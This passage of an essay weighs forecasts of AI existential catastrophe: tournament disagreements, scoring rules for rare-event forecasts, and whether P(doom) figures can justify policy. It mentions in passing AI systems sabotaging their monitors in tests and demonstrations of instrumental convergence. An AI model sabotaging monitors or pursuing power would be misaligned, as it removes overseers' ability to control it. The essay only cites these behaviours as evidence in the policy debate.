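The speed of AI progress is a poor test. The two groups gave almost the same probability to reliable coding. The mathematical question has already been resolved. *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems on the list. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had. It would also have moved the groups' median forecasts of catastrophe in opposite directions. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. These were ten-minute forecasts by small groups, so the differences may be noise,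 but they don't suggest that a mathematical breakthrough should settle anything about catastrophe. The LEAP experts, by contrast, gave much higher estimates when they assumed rapid progress, though their rapid scenario involved far more than mathematics.

Laboratory tests of alignment, such as the 2026 experiment on OLMo-3, fall somewhere in between. One of the 2023 questions was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, in different kinds of AI. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the sceptics 14%, but the median person in each group expected to learn nothing from the result about the risk of catastrophe. One concerned participant remarked that such behaviour isn't very difficult to demonstrate.

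### When people can't say what would move them

The collaboration also provides better examples than the essay's imaginary one of events that move people's forecasts in opposite directions. One question concerned a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Ten participants thought this would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it and four expected no effect. Some reasoned that such growth would mean very powerful AI, others that it would mean people had learned to control powerful AI. Both groups were split this way. The concerned participants also disagreed about the METR finding. Some took it as a sign that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought that evaluators who could detect such abilities would prompt governments to act.

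Even the same person may interpret an event differently at different times. The organisers asked twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if two AI disasters happened, the second much worse than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate was 37%, well above their starting point, when they had about ten minutes to answer, and 17%, below their starting point, when they had about an hour. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. If people don't know what Bayes factor they would assign to an event, asking them in advance gives only a weak check on what they say afterwards.

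Both groups were confident that they would change their estimates if people they already trusted changed their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, and would be about 32% if they didn't. Neither outcome would change the median sceptic's estimate. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction by AI at 5% or more by 2030. Relying on trusted people is reasonable if they change their minds because of new evidence, but the two groups are waiting for different people to interpret that evidence.

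Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. For a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, the median probability was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Sceptics who expect the danger to come centuries from now won't learn much about it from events in the 2020s.

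### Scoring the tournament

If evidence about AI can't correct a bad prior soon enough, a forecasting record might show whose prior to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

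The superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall on these questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). This weakens an argument Narayanan and Kapoor made the year before. They distrusted all the estimates of extinction risk, but said that anyone who relied on them should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters generally do better than subject experts.

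AI's progress in mathematics surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

On this question, the Bayes factor in the experts' favour is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts 79% of the weight, and their weighted estimate of extinction by AI would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. This is weak evidence that the experts were right to worry more, because the question is one of 38 and was chosen for its striking result. Since the groups tied overall, the superforecasters must have done better on other questions.

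Accuracy wasn't clearly associated with either higher or lower estimates of risk. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts in the tournament gave lower estimates of every risk, but predicting forecasts is a different skill from predicting events. A commenter on the tournament's announcement said that some of the strongest performers in a separate forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was very small and that the choice of names might have been biased.

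A more basic problem with these scores is that the institute found a surprising amount of agreement between the participants most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run questions. If two people make the same forecasts for 2025, scoring those forecasts can't show which of them is right about 2100. The screening argument therefore applies to forecasters' records as well as to evidence about AI.

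Skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections has nothing to do with aliens. Forecasting AI milestones is closer to forecasting AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can be skilled at forecasting milestones. But the two sides in 2023 agreed about the biggest milestone, AI that outperforms humans by 2100, and their median forecasts for catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 150.

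### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Even a long record might not reveal that a forecaster greatly exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. For a risk of one in a million, G's answer is 10,000 times too high.

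The number of events F needs for a 95% chance of getting the better score depends partly on the scoring rule. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F needs about a hundred million events with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

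The calculation is worth following, because the answer depends on a detail of the set-up. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The forecasters differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε, so F's average advantage per event under the log score is

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right]dp\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}=0.000025$$

This tiny advantage has to show through the luck in the scores. For a 95% chance that it does, the number of events must be about

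$$N\approx 2.7\times\frac{\text{variance of the difference in scores}}{(\text{average advantage})^2}$$

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast *different* sets of events. F might happen to get many events that are close to coin tosses, which nobody can forecast well, while G gets easier ones. The variance of the difference is then about 0.5 per pair of events, and N comes to about 2 billion. (Their figure of a hundred million is lower because they leave out constant factors.)

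Forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. F and G then give identical answers to 99% of them and get identical scores on those, so most of the luck cancels out. The remaining variance comes from rare events and is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The formula now gives 2.7/0.000025, or about 108,000 events. For the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, which gives about 81,000 events.

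| Events needed to expose G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with the constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |

These figures are rough. Among 108,000 events, about 1,080 would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those would happen, so the result depends heavily on those five. Still, using the same events reduces the requirement by a factor of about 20,000 for the log score and more than 20 million for the Brier score. The requirement is still far larger than what is available in practice. After three years, the tournament had answers to 38 questions, and if their probabilities were spread evenly, on average fewer than one would have a probability below 1%.

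A tournament limited to rare events would need far fewer questions. F and G agree on all but 1,080 of the 108,000 questions, and those 1,080 would be enough. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent dangers whose true chance is one in a million. G expects about three of them to happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. G's exaggeration is therefore detectable, but only with a type of tournament that hardly anyone runs.

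The opposite mistake shows up much faster. If a forecaster gives one in a million to an event that happens, their log score falls 9.2 points behind that of someone who said 1%. If both keep giving those probabilities, the first forecaster needs about 900 cases in which the event doesn't happen to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this asymmetry gives an uncertain forecaster a reason to report the higher end of their range. That is true in a sense, but the higher figure needn't distort what the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected log score by reporting the average, about 5%, which is also their credence.

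Researchers could expand Karger's proposal to test people on deaths from bee stings into a tournament that would expose G. They know how often many rare events occur, so they could ask hundreds of such questions and score the answers immediately. A forecaster who did well would have shown that they don't turn every small risk into 1%. But to treat that as a reason to trust their figure for AI, we would still have to decide that AI catastrophe belongs with those rare events, which is the reference class problem again.

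## Whether such numbers should guide policy

Governments can't wait for forecasters to prove themselves on hundreds of rare events before deciding what to do about AI. Objections to basing policy on estimates of catastrophe vary widely in strength. Some critics say a unique event, such as extinction by AI, has no probability at all. Others accept that it has one but say nobody can estimate it. A more modest objection is that people may hold whatever estimates they like, but a government can't use them to justify restricting what others do.

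### Whether a unique event has a probability

Frequentists, who equate probability with frequency, accept that the chance of drawing a white ball from an urn with 400 white and 600 black balls is 40%, because anyone can check this by drawing repeatedly. The probability of an AI catastrophe this century can't be checked this way because the century happens only once.

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Popper held that evidence can refute a theory but can't make it probable. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, by Vaden Masrani, describes how to make decisions without probabilities. People propose actions, criticise them for as long as the decision deserves, and choose the one that survives best. Many sensible committees work this way. But a pause in AI development might backfire, and carrying on might end in disaster, so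 both options are open to criticism. To choose between them, a committee has to judge which failure is more likely or worse, and that judgement requires something very like a probability.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answers the frequentists in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His best example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, the number is useful even though the event is unique, because things to which they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander suggests that anyone who refuses to call 17% a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

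This is a convincing reply to the claim that unique events can't have useful probabilities. It doesn't show that the figures for AI catastrophe are useful, since Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions whose outcomes became known. Alexander also says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the hosts of the podcast *Increments*, who say they aren't defending frequentism, criticize this use of 50%. They have a point, because treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how we divide them. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the 50%, since he thinks nobody is that ignorant about AI.

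### Whether anyone can estimate it

If a probability is a degree of belief, almost anyone who has thought about AI catastrophe has one, or at least a range. The complaint that nobody can estimate the risk must then mean that the evidence supports no particular number. Alexander replies that a probability doesn't have to convey how much evidence is behind it, and that people who want to know can ask. He would give a probability of 0.001% both to the claim that vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have tested, and to the claim that drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever proposed.

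That is right about what probabilities mean, but a legislator does need to ask whether the estimate is resilient, meaning that new evidence is unlikely to change it much. If it isn't, that is a reason to prefer policies that are easy to reverse.

Forecasters also argue that using numbers makes disagreements and mistakes easier to find. Suppose a sceptic calls the risk "negligible" and then puts it at one in a million. The sceptic adds that if AI shut down the US power grid for a day, their estimate would rise to one in a thousand. If they think there is a 1% chance of such a shutdown, their estimate today should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure they gave. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had only said "negligible". The corrected number may still be inaccurate, but it gives the sceptic and their opponents a specific claim to debate.

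### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more modest objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They have no quarrel with forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. Their argument is about the use of these forecasts by governments:

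1. A government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. So if it restricts AI because of a probability, it must be able to explain that probability to the public, and it has to get the explanation from the forecaster.
3. There are only three known ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record.
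4. Extinction by AI has no suitable reference class.
5. Nobody has a reliable theory of it either.
6. Personal judgements differ by orders of magnitude, and forecasting records can't show whose is right.
7. So, at present, no estimate of the risk can justify such a restriction.

They illustrate the fifth premise with Sherlock Holmes, who says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody understands AI that well. Some researchers have estimated how much computing an AI would need to match the human brain, but even if an estimate were correct, we still wouldn't know whether people would lose control of the AI.

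Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on advocates who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom, such as restrictions on releasing open AI models. They therefore discuss reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk and deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They would scrutinize low estimates in the same way if anyone used them to justify restrictive policies.

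The first premise is attractive, but developers aren't the only people whose freedom matters. If their systems might kill everyone, developers are exposing billions of people to a danger those people never agreed to. Mowshowitz (2026) therefore argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the burden is on developers, who need "a damn good reason" to keep building such systems. Governments already ban drunk driving, even though most drunk drivers get home safely. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that there are statistics on drunk driving. That is a good answer about the quality of the evidence, but it doesn't establish that freedom from restriction should count for more than freedom from danger.

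Declining to restrict AI also depends on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. This claim, too, has no record of past AI restrictions and extinctions to support it. Their other recommendation, to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible, is easier to defend. The same commenter suggested that governments also check whether those policies would be enough if the risk is high.

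Another commenter pointed out that legislators need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single P(doom). With an asteroid, we can estimate the danger if nobody tries to deflect it. With AI there is no obvious baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Suppose someone puts the risk at 2% because they expect strict regulation, and would put it at 10% without any. A legislator who takes the 2% to mean that regulation is unnecessary has misunderstood the forecast.

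Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works against a law whose only justification is that a respected scientist puts the risk at 10%. It works less well against a law whose supporters need to claim only that the risk is above some level and can cite evidence the public can inspect, such as tests in which AI systems sabotage their monitors.

### Quoting P(doom) in the autumn of 2026

Hubinger's post in September 2026 set off a public argument about whether anyone should quote such numbers. According to *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026), the post went viral the same week Amodei called for slower AI development, a call that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported.

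Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people who hear "10%" from a senior scientist assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has comparable evidence for extinction by AI. Gold wants researchers to explain what could go wrong without giving a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the danger is undefined and asks what other outcomes could be about as bad as extinction.

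These critics are right that a percentage can seem authoritative because of who quotes it. But a researcher who says only that the risk is "serious" could mean 0.1% or 50%, and those might call for different policies. It would be better to publish the number with a defined outcome, a date and the reasoning behind it. Carlsmith did this with his six premises, but it is hard to do in a social media post.

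Critics also question the motives of people who quote high numbers. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) suggests that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey is good evidence against a corporate plot, but much weaker evidence that 10% is right, since the researchers may be guessing too.

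Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the 10% to earlier prophecies by eminent people. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. Such failures are a reason to distrust confident experts, but Morgenthau's mistake was to treat the war as inevitable. If he had given it a 10% chance, its absence would hardly count against him. Mueller's examples also show why it can be better to state a probability.

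The longest exchange was between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of AI doom scenarios. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate on the grounds that such debates are a spectator sport, and said that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered with some of Pinker's own predictions. Since 2019, Pinker had repeatedly doubted that AI would become much more capable, and each time it did. This is a good reason not to rely on Pinker's judgement of AI's abilities. It is a weaker reason to dismiss his views on catastrophe, because the sceptics and worriers in the 2023 collaboration broadly agreed about what AI would eventually be able to do.

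In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) attacked Alexander's estimate of a one in five to one in three chance that AI wipes out humanity. Pinker noted that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison shows how large these numbers are. Traders betting on Rubio's chances can lose money if they are wrong, while nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points", but observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

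Even an accurate forecast can be useless for making a decision. Harford tells of planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone could know the exact probability of AI catastrophe and still not know which measures would help.

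### How much a decision needs from a prior

Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*, and the probability of that loss without the measure is *p*. (*C* here is the cost of the measure, whereas in the discussion of Rudner it was the cost of a catastrophe.) The expected loss is *pL* without the measure and (1 − *r*)*pL* with it, so the measure saves *rpL*. It is worth its cost when *rpL* is greater than *C*, or

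$$p>\frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as losing ten years of world output, or 1,000 units, where one unit is 1% of a year's output. The table shows how two people should judge measures that each remove a tenth of the risk.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold for *p* | Someone at 0.1% | Someone at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% | Adopt it | Adopt it |
| 1 | 1% | Reject it | Adopt it |
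| 30 | 30% | Reject it | Reject it |

The two people's estimates differ by a factor of 200, but the difference matters only for the measure that costs 1 unit. For the cheaper measure, even the sceptic's expected saving is 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 0.1 units, which is twice the cost, so a legislator could pass it without deciding who is right. Legislators need no estimate of *p* for the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, which have a net cost of zero or less and so are worth having even if the risk is negligible.

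Freitas-Groff argued in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) that a reasonable person could think the risk small, expect great benefits from AI, and still want to spend modest resources on the problem. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander supports campaigning for a much larger measure, a global pause. A pause would require enough sacrifice that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could easily disagree about it.

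The other quantities matter just as much as *p*. If the measures in the table removed only a hundredth of the risk, all the thresholds would be ten times higher. The threshold for the cheap measure would be 0.5%, so the sceptic should reject it. If someone thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the table assumes, perhaps because they count future generations, the thresholds are ten times lower. People who seem to disagree about P(doom) may therefore disagree about whether safety tests catch anything, or about how much future people matter.

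### Big bang, low bar

The threshold for taking a risk seriously falls as the possible loss grows. Price (2023) thinks people often forget this, and uses the title *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for it. Price criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that leading scientists in the field were worried and that *Nature* couldn't have had enough expertise to dismiss them with the confidence that such stakes require.

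Price compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its boosters might fail in cold weather, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the human species, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

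The slogan is right, but its implications depend on what "taking a risk seriously" involves. With the same values for *L* and *r* as before, a risk of 1 in 10 million would justify spending 0.00001 units to remove a tenth of it. If world output is about $120 trillion a year, that is $12 million. This would pay for a research institute, but a risk that small wouldn't come close to justifying a worldwide ban. The comparison with aviation also leaves out the benefits of flying. Grounding every aircraft would remove the remaining risk, but nobody thinks it would be worth losing those benefits.

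This helps explain why Price puts the burden of proof in the opposite place from Narayanan and Kapoor. Price quotes Heather Douglas, who contrasts criminal courts with emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. A law that stops people from developing AI is a little like a conviction, since it takes away somebody's freedom. Funding research or testing AI systems is more like examining a patient with chest pain, which requires much less evidence than operating, even in an emergency room.

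### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about similar reasoning in AI safety. Some people think extinction would be unfathomably bad because it would prevent all future people from existing. If so, existential risk should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is.

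In the formula, the threshold approaches zero as *L* grows without limit. Any measure that removes some of the risk then becomes worthwhile, whatever it costs. But if the same measure might also raise the risk of extinction, its possible harm is infinite too, and subtracting one infinite quantity from another has no defined result. Pascal's critics similarly objected that there might be a god who punishes belief.

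A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the usual case for reducing AI risk doesn't depend on an infinite loss or even on counting future people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an expected loss on this scale would have drastic implications for policy, which is why they dispute the probability instead. A 1% chance also isn't tiny in the way that makes Pascal's argument suspicious, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters.

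Pascal's problem is more likely to arise from *r*. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety, and writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. But nobody could tell whether the institute had reduced the risk by 0.1 points, a thousandth of that, or nothing. Even a thousandth of that reduction would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, so almost any guess makes the project look worthwhile. Supporters should therefore give some reason to think the work will reduce the risk at all, and compare it with other work the same people could do. Gowers says that Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute, readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

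### When precaution carries risks of its own

So far *r* has been positive, but some precautions could backfire. In the earlier example, a pause that helps removes a fifth of the risk, and one that backfires adds a fifth. If *q* is the probability that it helps, the expected fraction removed is

$$r=0.2q-0.2(1-q)=0.2(2q-1)$$

If a pause costs 1 unit, someone who gives it a 65% chance of helping gets *r* = 0.06 and a threshold of about 1.7%. At a 55% chance, *r* is 0.02 and the threshold is 5%. Below 50%, *r* is negative, and a pause isn't worth having even if it costs nothing. Raising *p* then weakens the case for a pause, because there is more risk for the pause to increase. So two people who both put the risk at 20% could disagree completely about a pause, and arguing about P(doom) wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

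A measure can also create a separate danger. Suppose enforcing a worldwide limit on AI requires an agency so powerful that it adds a 0.2% chance of a permanent dictatorship, a loss of 500 units. That adds 0.002 × 500, or 1 unit, to the expected loss. If the limit itself causes a loss of 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of AI catastrophe, the threshold for adopting it rises from 1% to 2%. The cures people would miss while waiting for better AI, which Bostrom emphasises, also count as a loss from the limit.

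Publicising frightening numbers could reduce support for measures that would reduce the risk, if the numbers make people fatalistic. Pinker has argued that a steady "drumbeat of doom" could lead people to give up and enjoy themselves while they can, according to *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*. Whether it does is an empirical question.

Agreeing on a precaution now but bringing it into force only if certain evidence appears can limit the harm if the precaution is a mistake. Suppose a measure has a threshold of 1%, and independent evaluators later report something to which everyone gives a Bayes factor of 20. A sceptic at 0.1% would move to about 2% and should then support the measure. The sceptic loses almost nothing by agreeing to the rule before the report, since they don't expect it to take effect. The worrier would rather act at once, but gets a law that the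 sceptic will vote for. The two still have to agree on the Bayes factor beforehand, which may be hard, since Blake, the sceptic in the 2023 collaboration, expected to be almost unmoved by the evaluators' most alarming finding.
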